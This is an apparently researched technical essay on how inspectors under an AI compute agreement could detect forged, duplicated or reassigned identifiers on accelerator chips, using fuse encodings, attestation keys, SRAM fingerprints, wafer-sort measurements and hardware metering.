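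Location signals would also depend on proving a chip's identity. A reply from Malaysia shows where an exported chip is only if that chip sent the reply. A fused number alone can't prove this, because software elsewhere could send the same number. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners. If the program records each GPU's identifier, Nvidia would have a list of where those GPUs were last seen. Gigabyte had no such list for the rack in Shanghai.

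## Detecting forged, copied and reassigned identifiers

A list of where each GPU was last seen is useful only if each identifier on it belongs to a single chip. People can falsify an identifier at several points between the fab and the data center, and this is hardest to catch when they control the fuses before anyone else has seen the die.

*Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (Guin, Huang and colleagues, 2014) sorts counterfeits into seven types: recycled, remarked, overproduced, defective, cloned, tampered with, and sold with forged documents. Recycled and remarked chips make up more than 80% of incidents, and many industry standards focus on them. Overproduced and supposedly defective chips, which come from inside a foundry, packaging firm or test site, would matter more for an AI agreement.

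| Who | What they can falsify | Trace for an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller, smuggler or data center operator | The label on a board or package | Remains of the old marking, or a fused number that belongs to another product |
| The same people | The number that software reports | A different number when the inspector reads the chip another way |
| The same people, with laboratory help | Fuses that the tester has already programmed | Extra programmed bits, or signs that someone opened the package |
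| Test site | A registration under another chip's number | Two attempts to register one number |
| Fab | Any number in a new die | An impossible number, a duplicate, or a number recorded as scrap |

### What an outsider can change

Relabelling usually leaves traces. Guin and colleagues describe finding remnants of an old marking under a new one, scratches, and the imprint of a heat sink on a supposedly unused chip, all at less than 10× magnification. Some counterfeiters remove the old text by blasting the surface with fine powder, which typically takes a microscope with at least 200× magnification to detect. X-rays can show that two packages with the same lot marking contain dies of different sizes.

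Reading the fuses is quicker when the chip still works. *Quantifiable Assurance* (2022) describes tracking a chip's ECID as a way to detect remarking. The inspector looks up the fused number and compares the model and grade on record with those on the label. As the smuggling cases showed, swapping the label works only if the inspector doesn't switch the machine on.

An operator who makes software report false numbers leaves no mark on the chip, so the inspector has to read some GPUs by a second route, such as the JTAG port, and compare the results. If 5% of the GPUs in a building reported false numbers, second readings on 60 randomly chosen GPUs would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one.

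Altering the fuses is much harder. Cankaya argues that an attacker with electrical access could corrupt an ECID by programming more fuses but couldn't set it to an arbitrary value. Setting an arbitrary value would require rebuilding the circuit with a focused ion beam, which works only on bare silicon, so the attacker would have to remove the package and replace it convincingly. They would have to repeat this process for each chip. A laboratory could look for damaged bonds and mismatched materials. Cankaya expects acid residues to be detectable too, but found no published work that demonstrates this for tampering.

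### Why added bits show

A programmed fuse can't return from 1 to 0, so an outsider who programs more fuses can change a wafer number only to certain others. Wafer 17, or 010001 in binary, could become wafer 19, 21, 23 or 25. It couldn't become wafer 16 or 18, because both need a 0 in the last bit, where 17 already has a 1.

Someone trying to copy one chip's number onto another chip would almost always find a fuse already blown where the copied number needs it intact. For two random 64-bit numbers, the chance that the first can be changed into the second by blowing more fuses is (3/4)⁶⁴, or about one in 100 million. But dies from the same wafer share most of their bits. Changing a die's recorded position from X = 6 to X = 7 requires blowing only one more fuse, and the result is a plausible number that belongs to the neighbouring die.

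A chip can expose such a change by storing the number beside its complement, in which every 0 becomes a 1 and every 1 becomes a 0. Take the four-bit number 0110:

```
                          number   complement
As programmed              0110       1001
After one added fuse       0111       1001
What 0111 would require    0111       1000
```

In the first row, every pair contains one 0 and one 1. Programming one more fuse turns the last pair into two 1s. To hide the change, the attacker would have to turn the last bit of the complement back to 0, but a programmed fuse can't be reset. Programming any other fuse would create another invalid pair, because every remaining 0 is already paired with a 1.

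Molnar, Kohno and colleagues proposed this in *Tamper-Evident, History-Independent, Subliminal-Free Data Structures on PROM Storage* to stop people from changing ballots stored in voting machines after the polls close. Bits in their memory change in the opposite direction, only from 1 to 0, and each bit sits next to its partner. They write 0 as 01 and 1 as 10, so 101 becomes 100110. Any later change leaves a pair that matches neither pattern.

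Storing a complement doubles the number of fuses. *Deterministic History-Independent Strategies for Storing Information on Write-Once Memories*, by Moran, Naor and Segev, describes a method that needs fewer. The chip stores the number followed by a count of its zeros. For example, 0110 has two zeros, so the count is 010. Blowing another fuse in the number leaves only one zero, so the count should become 001. But a binary number can't get smaller unless at least one of its 1s becomes a 0, and a blown fuse can't be restored, so the old count can't be corrected. A 64-bit identifier would need 64 extra fuses for a complement but only seven for a count.

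The complement also helps inspectors distinguish tampering from wear. A pair of 1s suggests an extra programmed fuse, while a pair of 0s suggests that a programmed fuse now reads as blank. If the wafer 17 die from the earlier example read as wafer 16, the changed bit and its complement would both be 0, and the inspector would know to repeat the reading before suspecting tampering.

These checks can't detect a false number that the fab writes at the outset. If the true number is 0110 and the tester writes 1010, it can write the matching complement, 0101, in the same step, so every pair is valid. Someone who takes a blank die from the scrap can do the same. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their scheme, which anyone could defeat by swapping the whole storage unit for an identical-looking one with different totals. They rely on physical security to prevent that.

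### False numbers written in the factory

A die with a false identifier can otherwise be physically genuine. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) describes software that identifies a memory chip's manufacturer and part number from measurements of the chip. The method can't distinguish overproduced chips from authorised ones, because a foundry that runs extra wafers of an unmodified design produces chips with the same features. A laboratory examining a hidden accelerator would have the same difficulty.

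A dishonest test site could also interfere with the register. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) considers a site that copies a chip's ID during the chip's first registration and uses it to register a counterfeit. The proposed registry refuses requests to register an ID that is already enrolled. This blocks whichever chip registers second, which may be the genuine one. An agreement's register should therefore keep the details of every refused attempt, and inspectors should examine both chips.

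Semiconductor Engineering's *Untrusted Analog Components Add Risks For Critical Infrastructure* concludes that ECIDs are no longer adequate for chip security or a trusted supply chain, because they can be duplicated or tampered with unless they are immutable and unclonable. Several of its sources work for companies that sell alternatives, but the criticism is fair if the number has to prove a chip's identity by itself. Inspectors with a complete die register can still learn a lot from a number that can be copied, because a forger has to choose which number to use.

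### Checking whether the number could exist

The earlier checks on format would catch careless inventions. With the fab's declarations to compare against, inspectors can apply much stricter ones.

| Check | Example of a failure | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer number | Wafer 25 from a lot declared with 24 wafers | The test program counted wafers instead of reading their marks |
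| Position | X = 14 on a wafer with nine columns | The test floor started counting from a different point |
| Lot code | A code the fab never issued | The chip is older than the register, or software shortened the code |
| Product | An accelerator from a lot declared as phone chips | A clerical error in the lot list |
| Dates | A package engraved in May around a die from a lot finished in July | A wrong clock on the engraving machine |

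The lot code is the strongest of these. The Tegra layout allows about 60 million five-character codes, so if a fab has issued 1,000 of them, a forger who picks a valid-looking code at random has a one in 60,000 chance of matching a real one. This check works only if the fab has already committed to its list of lots.

Identifiers often contain no date, so inspectors must get one from the lot's records. They can then compare it with the date engraved on the package and, if they can read it, the year and week of manufacture stored in each memory stack. A package can't be older than the memory inside it. Some identifiers also include the version of the test program, which inspectors can check against the claimed test date. If the designer released version 3.2 in March, a die that the fab says it tested in January shouldn't carry that version.

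A real case shows what such checks can and can't settle. In December 2009 chumby, a maker of small internet devices, traced a sudden rise in assembly failures to about a thousand Kingston memory cards. According to bunnie studios' *On MicroSD Problems*, the cards came from a sanctioned Kingston distributor. Their identification data were very odd:

| Field | Suspect card | Normal card or expected value |
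|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing date | 00/2000, the value of an unset field | A real date; 2 GB cards of this type didn't exist in 2000 |
| Serial number | 2,400 | 2,623,720,166 |
| Printed lot code | The same on the whole batch | Different for every tray of 96 |
| Manufacturer code | A value the investigator didn't recognise | The code found on other cards with Toshiba parts |

The blog suggests that the low serial numbers could be a sign of a "ghost shift", in which workers run a production line off the books at night, often with material meant for scrap. Cards from such a run can look authentic because they come from the same machines as the real ones. The suspect card also used the same controller chip as an outright fake bought in a Shenzhen market. Kingston insisted that the cards were authentic and exchanged them, but never explained the numbers. The investigator did not go so far as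 to call them fake.

Careless programming by a legitimate supplier could have produced the same data. A customer could only ask Kingston to explain it, but inspectors with rights under an agreement could demand the production records for that lot and visit the line.

A forger with inside knowledge would pass all of these checks by using a real lot, wafer and position. But if the register covers every position on every declared wafer, that identifier already belongs to a die. The forger must either copy the identifier of a working chip or take one from a die that never became a product.

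### Looking for duplicates

Suppose a fab makes *N* undeclared chips and gives each one the number of a different declared chip. Inspectors read a random share *p* of the originals and a random share *q* of the copies. They notice a particular pair only if they read both chips, which happens with probability *p*·*q*, so the expected number of matched pairs is:

```
matched pairs = N · p · q
```

For 4,000 undeclared chips, the results are:

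| Share read of both originals and copies | Expected matched pairs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | 33% |
| 2% | 1.6 | 80% |
| 3% | 3.6 | 97% |
| 10% | 40 | Nearly 100% |

The share of pairs found is the product of the shares read from each group, so reading ten times as many chips from each finds a hundred times as many pairs. Inspectors who read 1% of each group will examine about 40 of the copies but have a two-in-three chance of recognising none of them.

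If a register gives every declared chip's location, an inspector needs to read only one of those 40 copies to find a conflict, because the register lists that copy's number at a different location. A second inspector can then read the original at the registered location while the first keeps the copy under observation, which rules out the possibility that one chip moved between the sites.

Operators can do much of the work of finding copied identifiers by each submitting a list of the identifiers in their data centers. A computer can then sort the identifiers of all frontier chips, an estimated 20.2 million, and find every repeat in seconds. A dishonest operator could leave out the copies or list false numbers for them, so inspectors would still need to check randomly chosen chips against the list.

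Neither method helps if the copies are in a building that inspectors never enter, because *q* is then zero. But a fab has little reason to copy numbers onto chips it expects to stay hidden. Copying is more useful for chips whose numbers somebody may eventually read, such as those sold abroad or installed in a declared data center to replace chips that have gone elsewhere.

Fabs could also reuse one number many times, which would be easier to catch. If 4,000 undeclared chips shared 400 copied numbers, ten chips to each, inspectors who read 1% of all chips would expect about 1.8 matches among the copies alone. If all 4,000 had the same number, the inspectors would see it about 40 times.

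When inspectors find two chips with the same ID, they need to work out which is the copy. Semiconductor Engineering's *Plugging Gaps In The IC Supply Chain* notes that packaging firms can link a die's ID to its finished package. Their records should therefore match the substrate and package codes of only one of the two chips. Inspectors may be able to use the other chip's memory stacks to trace whoever supplied the parts. If neither package matches, both chips may be copies, with the original somewhere else.

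### Duplicates with innocent causes

Inspectors should expect false alarms, because chip users have reported duplicate identifiers for years and many of the documented cases had ordinary causes.

In November 2024, forum user PB_NL reported in *STM32L162VCT6D* (2024) that ten STM32 processors all returned the same supposedly unique 96-bit number. Chips from a batch a year older shared a different number, and two newly bought ones shared a third. PB_NL wondered whether they were clones. Another user pointed out that the last third of the number sits at offset 14 in hexadecimal, which is 20 in decimal. PB_NL had used 14 in decimal and was reading the wrong part of the memory.

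The published readings fit this explanation. The first part of each number contains readable characters followed by a byte whose value is 8, 25 or 23, depending on the batch. If that byte is the wafer number, as the layout suggests, each batch came from a single wafer. In that case, PB_NL correctly read the lot and wafer, which the chips in each batch shared, but missed the bits that differed between chips. PB_NL didn't post a corrected reading, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

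In an older case, apparent duplicates were traced to a reading error. In *Unique Device ID not unique!*, the user gestur (2013) reported that at least two related STM32 chips had the same number, and a second user reported the same problem on three more. They had read three neighbouring addresses, but this family stores the last part of the number separately. When the second user read the right addresses, the numbers were unique. In 2016 someone added that a function in STMicroelectronics' own software library also used the wrong address. Inspectors using a maker's official tool could therefore get the same false duplicate as other people and mistake the agreement for confirmation.

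According to a user in *Unique 96bit ID meaning and its shortening*, a thread started by kinovicf (2013), the manufacturer's manual for another STM32 family states that the identifier is unique "for any device and in any context". When that user asked about duplicates, another replied that people can still make mistakes in the implementation and that production tests should catch them.

Software can also drop part of an identifier. MCU on Eclipse's *Getting a 96bit Unique ID for each Kinetis Device using MCUXpresso SDK* (2020) describes a class in which students found the same identifier on several robots. The NXP chips had 128-bit identifiers, but NXP's software returned only 96 of the bits because a setting was missing. Adding the setting made the full identifier available.

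Manufacturers deliberately issue some duplicate identifiers. NXP's *MIFARE product and handling of UIDs* (2018) explains that the older four-byte identifiers on its contactless-card chips allowed only about 3.7 billion usable values, so the company ran out and began to reuse old ones. NXP recommends seven-byte identifiers for systems that need unique numbers. According to manual text reproduced in the blog post *FPGA DNA*, up to 32 of Xilinx's reconfigurable chips in one family can share the 57-bit identifier that designs normally use, but the full 64-bit value in the fuses is always unique.

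Shortening identifiers to save space could create the same problem in a register. If the identifiers of 20.2 million chips were reduced to random-looking 32-bit values, about 47,500 pairs would match by chance. With 64-bit values, the chance of even one match would be about one in 90,000. Inspectors should therefore store the whole identifier, along with the chip's model and the method they used to read it.

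Identifiers can also look suspicious without being duplicates. In *Possible counterfeit STM32F405?* (June 2025), the user BPrac.1 asked whether two drone controllers bought from the same shop about a month apart contained clones, because the last 64 bits of their chips' 96-bit identifiers were identical. Others replied that the chips came from the same wafer and differed only in their X and Y positions on it.

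These reports come mostly from users of small, cheap chips, so they don't show how often data-center GPUs have these problems. But the same causes could affect any chip, and they leave a recognisable pattern. A wrong address or a missing field usually affects a whole batch, and the duplicates disappear when someone reads the raw fuses correctly. A careful forger would use each copied number only once. A software problem is therefore a more likely explanation for two hundred chips sharing one number than for two chips in different countries whose numbers still match when read directly from the fuses.

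A single misread fuse can still produce an isolated pair of matching identifiers, because it can give a die the same identifier as the die in the same position on another wafer. Reading the chip again at a different temperature or voltage may reveal a weak fuse.

### A working chip with a scrapped die's number

A fab can avoid duplicates by using the numbers of dies that never became products. In the earlier balance of 63,000 dies, the fab declared 39,280 as scrap, 600 as lost in assembly and 120 as samples. That leaves 40,000 genuine numbers without a working chip, each with a declared lot, a real wafer and a valid position.

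There are two ways a working chip can carry the number of a die recorded as a failure. The fab may have recorded a good die as a failure and diverted it with its own number still in the fuses, so the number is genuine but the test record is false. Or the fab may have secretly made an extra wafer and given its dies the numbers of dies that really did fail. Counting the scrap can expose the first scheme, because the diverted dies are missing from the store, but not the second, because all the failed dies are still there.

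The inspector can detect both by looking up the recorded bin, provided that the fab had already committed to it. A working chip can have a failing bin even if the fab is honest. The die may have passed a later retest that was never entered in the register, or the designer may have recovered it for a lower-grade product. If the fab can't produce a dated record of either, the inspector should look for the original die in the scrap.

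| What the inspector finds in the scrap | What probably happened |
|---|---|
| A gap where the die should be | The fab or packaging firm diverted that die |
| A dead die with the same number | Someone put its number into another die |
| A dead die in that place with blank fuses | The tester never wrote its number, and someone used it elsewhere |
| Only crushed silicon | The answer depends on whether anyone read the die before its destruction |

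This search is practical only if the rejected dies are still on their frames, where each die's position shows which one it is. If 39,280 dies are loose, inspectors might have to test thousands to find one identifier. Inspectors can often still read a dead die's identifier, since a defect in a processing block needn't affect the fuses. If they can't, a laboratory could try to read the fuses under a microscope.

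Inspectors could avoid most of this work by having the fab read and record every rejected die's number while the die is still on the wafer, before destroying it, and watching a random sample of the readings. At five seconds a die, 39,280 readings would take about 55 hours on one machine. The register would then list the numbers as retired, and any chip that later returned one would be duplicating the number of a die the inspectors knew had been destroyed.

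Designers should make a 1 in the pass/fail field mean "reject". A programmed fuse cannot be reset, so nobody can turn a rejected die back into a pass. If a 1 meant "pass", anyone able to program one more fuse could upgrade a rejected die. A fab planning to divert a good die would leave the reject fuse unprogrammed, so inspectors should check that fuse on a random sample of declared failures before the wafers leave the test floor.

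When accelerators fail in service, their numbers also become available for reuse. If 3% of the world's estimated 20.2 million frontier chips failed each year, an illustrative rate, that would free about 600,000 numbers. Owners should have to report failed chips and show inspectors the remains. Otherwise, a cheating fab could use those numbers without needing any from its own scrapped chips.

A more ambitious approach would have someone other than the fab decide which dies have failed. Rahman, Forte and colleagues (2014), in *CSST*, point out a flaw in earlier schemes that lock each chip until the design's owner supplies a key. The foundry needs unlocked chips for testing, so it can understate its yield and ask for more keys. Their alternative keeps every die locked during testing and scrambles each die's test results differently.

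1. Each die generates a random number and uses it to lock its functions and scramble its test results. It reveals that number only in an encrypted form that the design's owner can read.
2. The foundry tests the wafer and sends the owner each die's ECID, encrypted number and scrambled result.
3. The owner calculates what a good die with that random number should have returned and decides which dies pass.
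4. The packaging firm tests the passing dies again with a new random number from the owner, so it can't simply resend the old results.
5. The owner sends a separate unlocking key for each ECID that passes.

A fab that spoiled the test of a good die would gain nothing, because the owner would reject the die and it would stay locked. Putting a dead die's ECID on a hidden die wouldn't help either. The hidden die would have its own random number and need its own key, and the owner would see a request for a die it had already rejected. Rahman and colleagues also limit what the fab can learn from the scrambled results, which differ from the true ones in about half their bits.

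*Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019) criticises schemes of this type because they require changes to the hardware, complicate the supply chain and add a tedious unlocking step for every chip. They also can't protect accelerators whose designs are already in production. The scheme as described has no obvious way to accept a die that has one faulty block but could still be sold, because that die would return the wrong result.

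For an AI agreement, the larger problem is that the design's owner might help the fab or answer to the same government. A neutral body could instead hold the owner's private key and count the dies it unlocks. Companies would then depend on that body to release their products, and some governments would probably refuse to let an outside organisation delay their chip supply. A government could also order a version of the chip without the lock, but the fab would need new masks, and inspectors who opened one of these chips could compare its layout with the declared design.

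## Tying a chip to its record with keys and physical measurements

Anyone who can program a blank die can give it another die's number. A secret key is harder to copy, because a chip can prove it has the key without revealing it. The random differences between chips' transistors are even harder to reproduce. Inspectors could use either the key or these differences to check a fused number. A third method, remote unlocking, keeps a die from working until someone outside the fab approves it.

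Each method depends on someone creating the key, taking the first measurements or deciding which dies to unlock while the chip is new. If the party under inspection does this alone, the result is still only that party's claim.

### Signing a fresh challenge

A chip that can sign messages has a private key, which stays inside the chip, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. An inspector sends the chip a random number, called a nonce, and the chip signs it with its private key. The inspector then checks the signature with the public key.

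The toy example below uses RSA, an older signature method. The private key is 7, the public key is 3, and the signer and the verifier both keep only the remainder after dividing by 33.

```
Challenge 4:   chip returns        4⁷ mod 33 = 16
               inspector checks   16³ mod 33 = 4
Challenge 5:   chip returns        5⁷ mod 33 = 14
               inspector checks   14³ mod 33 = 5
```

A fake chip that had recorded the answer 16 and sent it in reply to challenge 5 would fail, because applying the public key to 16 gives 4. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key. Nvidia's GPUs use 384-bit keys of a different type, and nobody knows a practical way to calculate the private key from the public one.

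Nvidia introduced its keys for confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from whoever runs the server. The customer's software needs to know that it is talking to a real GPU before it sends anything. Nvidia therefore burns a unique private key into the fuses of every H100 and keeps the public key to make a certificate for the device. Much of the rest is undocumented, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how the system works from Nvidia's patents, its open-source code and experiments on an H100. A check goes roughly like this:

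1. As the GPU starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key pair, the attestation key. It signs a certificate for this key with the fused key.
2. The verifier, a program that the customer runs, collects a chain of five certificates and checks that each one is valid. It replaces the root certificate supplied by the GPU's driver with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver.
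3. The verifier asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
4. The verifier requests a report. The GPU returns one with the nonce and 64 measurement records, signed with the attestation key.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with reference values from Nvidia.

| Certificate | Who vouches for it | Where the verifier gets it |
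|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU, using its fused key | The GPU |
| Device identity | Nvidia's provisioning authority | The GPU |
| Provisioner | Nvidia's authority for that model | The driver |
| Model | Nvidia's root authority | The driver |
| Root | Nvidia's root authority itself | The verifier's own copy |

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results that the verifier reports, including whether the nonce matched, whether the GPU's debugging features were on, and an identifier for the device. Some versions also give the GPU's UUID, which inspectors could compare with an operator's inventory. None of the listed results gives the die's lot, wafer or position on the wafer, so inspectors would still need a record that links the public key to a die.

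The nonce proves that the reply is new, but not that it came from the GPU in front of the inspector. An operator could forward the challenge to a genuine GPU in another building and send back its reply. Inspectors can prevent this by moving the GPU to their own server, with no network connection. They can check for revoked certificates afterwards. The server needs a processor that supports confidential computing, as many recent AMD and Intel models do.

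A valid signature also gives no information about the board. A buyer asked on Nvidia's forum whether two second-hand H100 cards were counterfeit, because the cards reported the device code of a different H100 version. A reply in the thread, *GPU authenticity*, said the signature check could confirm, "to a degree of certainty", that the chips were real. But the check would still succeed if someone had unsoldered a chip from one kind of module and got it to work on another. This helps in tracing dies, because the key stays with the die when someone changes the board.

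### Who creates and certifies the key

In its account of the H100, Nvidia doesn't say where the private key comes from. A circuit on the die could generate it, so that no other machine ever has a copy. Or equipment on the test floor could generate it and write it into the fuses, in which case that equipment could have kept a copy. The finished chip would respond the same way in both cases.

Certification may also happen close to the production line. For its networking switch trays, Nvidia (2026) describes a root authority, a second authority at headquarters, and provisioning authorities for each manufacturing facility that certify individual devices. Gu and colleagues found that a provisioning authority also signs GPU certificates, though the procedure for GPUs may differ. An agreement would need to establish where the provisioning authorities' signing machines are and who can use them.

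If a packaging firm hides dies without Nvidia's help and can't get signatures from a provisioning authority, its hidden GPUs will have no valid certificates. They could still train models, because an H100 runs with confidential computing switched off, but they would fail an inspector's challenge. The key is good evidence in this case because the firm doesn't control the certificates.

If the designer is also cheating, it has several options.

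| What the designer does | What an inspector sees | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Certifies an undeclared GPU | A genuine GPU with its own key | No entry for that key in a register made earlier |
| Puts one key into two GPUs | Two valid answers | The same public key in two places |
| Keeps a copy of a key and answers with software | A valid answer from a fake | Moving the GPU to the inspector's server, or opening it |

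Certifying undeclared GPUs is the most serious of these, because the certificates would be genuine. An agreement could require the designer to enter every device certificate in a public log, like the logs used for website certificates, and inspectors could treat any GPU missing from the log as undeclared. In the earlier die balance, the fab declared 23,000 finished chips and hid about 4,200. Logging the hidden chips would bring the log to at least 27,000 entries, more than the fab declared, and any hidden chip left out of the log would fail an inspection.

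A laboratory might also steal a private key from a finished chip by reading its eFuses under an electron microscope, unless the designer scrambled the key. Gu and colleagues note that such physical attacks fall outside Nvidia's promised security and are likely to destroy the chip. A smuggler would gain little by destroying one accelerator to copy its identity. A fab could gain more by taking keys from failed dies and writing them into blank ones.

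### Recognising a chip by its memory

A physical unclonable function (PUF) measures differences left by manufacturing instead of storing a secret. A common type uses SRAM, the fast memory found on nearly every digital chip. An SRAM cell has two matching halves that push against each other when the power comes on. Random differences between the transistors usually make one half slightly stronger, so the cell tends to start with the same value each time. The starting values of a few thousand cells form a pattern that varies from chip to chip. According to Semiconductor Engineering, designers most often use 256 or 1,024 bytes of SRAM.

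Someone first has to enroll the chip by recording its usual pattern. Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* by switching each chip on 50 times at 25 °C and taking the most common value of every cell. They enrolled 28 boards, 14 for each of two related STM32 processors. They then took 150 new readings from each board at three temperatures and counted how many bits differed from the enrolled pattern.

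| Processor | Average difference at 10 °C | At 25 °C | At 50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| STM32F401RE | 5.29% | 3.87% | 5.35% |
| STM32F446RE | 6.79% | 4.24% | 7.72% |

The worst F446RE reading at 50 °C differed by 11.4%. The temperature change between enrollment and the later reading matters more than the temperature itself. Inspectors should be able to manage this, because they can read the pattern only when the chip powers up, and they can let it cool first. The fab would then have to enroll the die near room temperature, even if it runs the rest of wafer sort hot.

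Patterns from different chips differ much more than repeated readings of one chip. *Pitfall of the Strongest Cells in Static Random Access Memory* reports differences of at most 13.4% between readings from the same chip and at least 44% between readings from different chips. An inspector who counted any difference below 25% as a match would have made no mistakes on those measurements.

Not all PUFs separate chips so well. *An arbiter PUF secured by remote random reconfigurations of an FPGA* (2016) describes a circuit in which two signals race along matching paths and the winner determines each bit. Fingerprints from different chips disagreed on only 29.7% of their bits. The study accepted two fingerprints as coming from the same chip if they differed in no more than 12 bits. If a fingerprint has *n* bits and two chips disagree on each bit with probability *p*, the chance of a false match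 at a threshold of *t* is:

```
false-match rate = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ     for i = 0 to t
```

This gave a false-match rate of 2.4 in 100,000 and a false-reject rate of about seven in a billion. Both are estimates from a statistical model, since nobody could test billions of chips. Raising the threshold would reduce false rejections but increase false matches.

Whether that false-match rate is acceptable depends on how many records the inspector has to check. If a GPU's fused number is present, the inspector compares the fingerprint with the record for that one die, and a wrong chip has about one chance in 42,000 of passing. If the number is missing and the inspector searches the records of all 20.2 million frontier chips, about 480 of them would match by chance. The fingerprint would need more bits to identify a chip without the number.

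Some systems turn the noisy pattern into a stable key with an error-correcting method called a fuzzy extractor. In a simplified example, the key is the single bit 1, which the chip repeats three times as 111. Suppose three memory cells read 101 at enrollment. The chip compares the two strings and stores 010, with a 1 wherever they differ. If one cell later flips and the cells read 100, applying the stored 010 gives 110. Two of the three bits are 1, so the chip recovers the correct key bit. Real systems use longer codes that correct more errors and reveal less about the key.

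Aging is a greater concern for accelerators than temperature. Transistors change slightly with use, and some evenly balanced memory cells begin to power up with the opposite value. *VLSI Design of Trusted Virtual Sensors* found about 87% of cells stable enough to identify a chip in ten samples of a 90-nanometre TSMC memory. Its aging test lasted only 171 hours, about a week, at 75 °C, while a data-center GPU may run hot for years. Inspectors could handle gradual changes by recording a new pattern at each visit, so that each reading only has to match the previous one.

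Aging could also help inspectors. *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) proposes using the cells that aging affects most to tell used chips from new ones. If a fab said a die had sat in its stockroom since production, a change in those cells would suggest that someone had been running it.

Most trials of these methods have been small and used small chips. *SRAM-Based PUF Readouts* (Vinagrero, Martin and colleagues, 2023) published measurements from 84 microcontrollers to support larger studies. Accelerators have plenty of SRAM, but inspectors may not be able to read it before the chip clears it. *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs* (Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen, 2015) reported that ordinary software could read usable start-up patterns from an Nvidia GTX 295, an old graphics card. It found none in a newer GPU, and an AMD processor cleared or overwrote its memory too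 early. An H100 also wipes its memory when it starts in confidential mode. Inspectors would probably need the maker to provide a special test mode.

Someone who knows a chip's pattern could build a device that returns it. SEMI's *Stopping Counterfeits with Physics* (2026) summarises a talk by Bertrand Cambou of High Entropy Security, who said that attackers can sometimes replicate SRAM PUFs by measuring them closely. He proposes checking for the natural noise and drift of a real chip. A capable forger could imitate some of that noise, so inspectors would still want to connect their own equipment directly to the die.

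### Matching a packaged chip to its wafer-sort measurements

A fab already measures every die at wafer sort. Repeating those measurements on a packaged chip might show which die it was, even without a PUF or any fused number.

*Process variation as die level traceability* (Lettens, Dobbelaere and colleagues, 2022), a patent belonging to the chipmaker onsemi, describes how a manufacturer could match a chip to its test record using Zener diodes. These components conduct backwards above a certain voltage, which varies slightly from one diode to the next. The tester records that voltage for perhaps 20 diodes on each die. When a customer returns a faulty chip, the manufacturer measures its diodes again and looks for the die with the most similar recorded voltages. The circuit may already contain enough diodes, and according to the patent, resistors, transistors or capacitors could also be used.

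The voltages drift with age and temperature, but they tend to drift together, so the pattern of high and low values survives. The method therefore uses correlation, which ignores a shift that affects all values equally. A correlation of 1 means two sets of readings rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The patent treats 0.9 or more as a match. The voltages below are invented.

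| Chip or die | Diode 1 | Diode 2 | Diode 3 | Diode 4 | Diode 5 | Correlation with returned chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned chip | 5.13 | 5.26 | 5.08 | 5.20 | 5.19 | |
| Die A at wafer sort | 5.10 | 5.22 | 5.05 | 5.18 | 5.15 | 0.99 |
| Die B at wafer sort | 5.17 | 5.08 | 5.12 | 5.21 | 5.06 | −0.24 |

Die A is the match, even though every voltage has risen. Five diodes would be too few in practice, because if readings from different dies were unrelated, about 1.9% of wrong dies, or 28 in a lot of 1,500, would reach a correlation of 0.9 by chance. With 20 diodes, the chance for each wrong die falls to about one in 30 million.

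Those odds are too favourable for ordinary test records. Neighbouring dies have similar measurements, and many measurements on one die rise and fall together, so 1,000 test results may contain much less information than 1,000 independent ones. Inspectors would also have to subtract each test's average result before comparing dies. Otherwise, any two dies of the same product would look alike because they share the same typical values, which might be 10 amps on one test and 0.7 volts on another.

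The patent gives no accuracy figures, and no public trial appears to have matched packaged accelerators to their wafer-sort results. A chipmaker could easily run one by taking 1,000 packaged chips with known fused numbers, hiding the numbers from the analysts, and counting how many chips the analysts matched to the right die. The trial should include chips used in data centers for several years. Packaging changes the electrical connections and the way heat leaves the die, so some tests may work much better than others.

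If it works, this method would expose a hidden working die that carries a dead die's number, without a search of the scrap store. The hidden die's measurements wouldn't match those the fab committed to for the dead die. To avoid detection, the fab would have to plan the swap before its commitment and file the hidden die's measurements under the dead die's number. Retesting a random sample of declared dies soon after wafer sort would give inspectors a chance to catch this swap too.

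### Which fab made the chip

Measurements can also suggest which fab made a chip. The clearest public example is the work by Ahmadi and colleagues mentioned earlier, which covered one 65-nanometre radio chip made at two fabs. That test is too narrow to show how well the method would work on current accelerators.

Inspectors would need reference chips from each fab and would have to replace them as engineers adjusted the process. They should also compare only chips with the same design. Both STM32 processors in the study by Zeinzinger and colleagues use 90-nanometre technology, yet one was noticeably noisier. An inspector who compared different products could mistake a design difference for evidence of a different fab.

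Even software that was right 99% of the time would wrongly flag about 30 of 3,000 legitimate chips. It would be more useful for judging a large batch as a whole, since it is less likely to be wrong in the same way about many chips, though it could misjudge all the chips from one unusual lot. No reference chips would be available from a secret fab, so the software could show only that the fab's chips looked unlike the known ones.

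Fab attribution would help if a country declared one fab and secretly made the same accelerator at another, but it would not reveal extra wafers from the declared fab.

### Dies that need permission to work

With hardware metering, a designer counts the chips that its foundry makes by having each die start locked. EPIC, a scheme from 2008, shows the basic exchange:

1. When the tester first powers up a die, the die generates its own key pair and stores it permanently.
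2. The foundry sends the die's public key to the design owner.
3. The owner encrypts an unlocking code with that public key, signs the message and sends it back.
4. The die checks the owner's signature, decrypts the code with its private key and starts to work.

The foundry can't use the same message to unlock another die, because each die has a different private key. The owner also learns how many dies the foundry has requested codes for. Secure Split-Test, the approach behind the scheme by Rahman and colleagues described earlier, adds the test result to this exchange. The owner judges each die's scrambled result and unlocks only the dies that pass.

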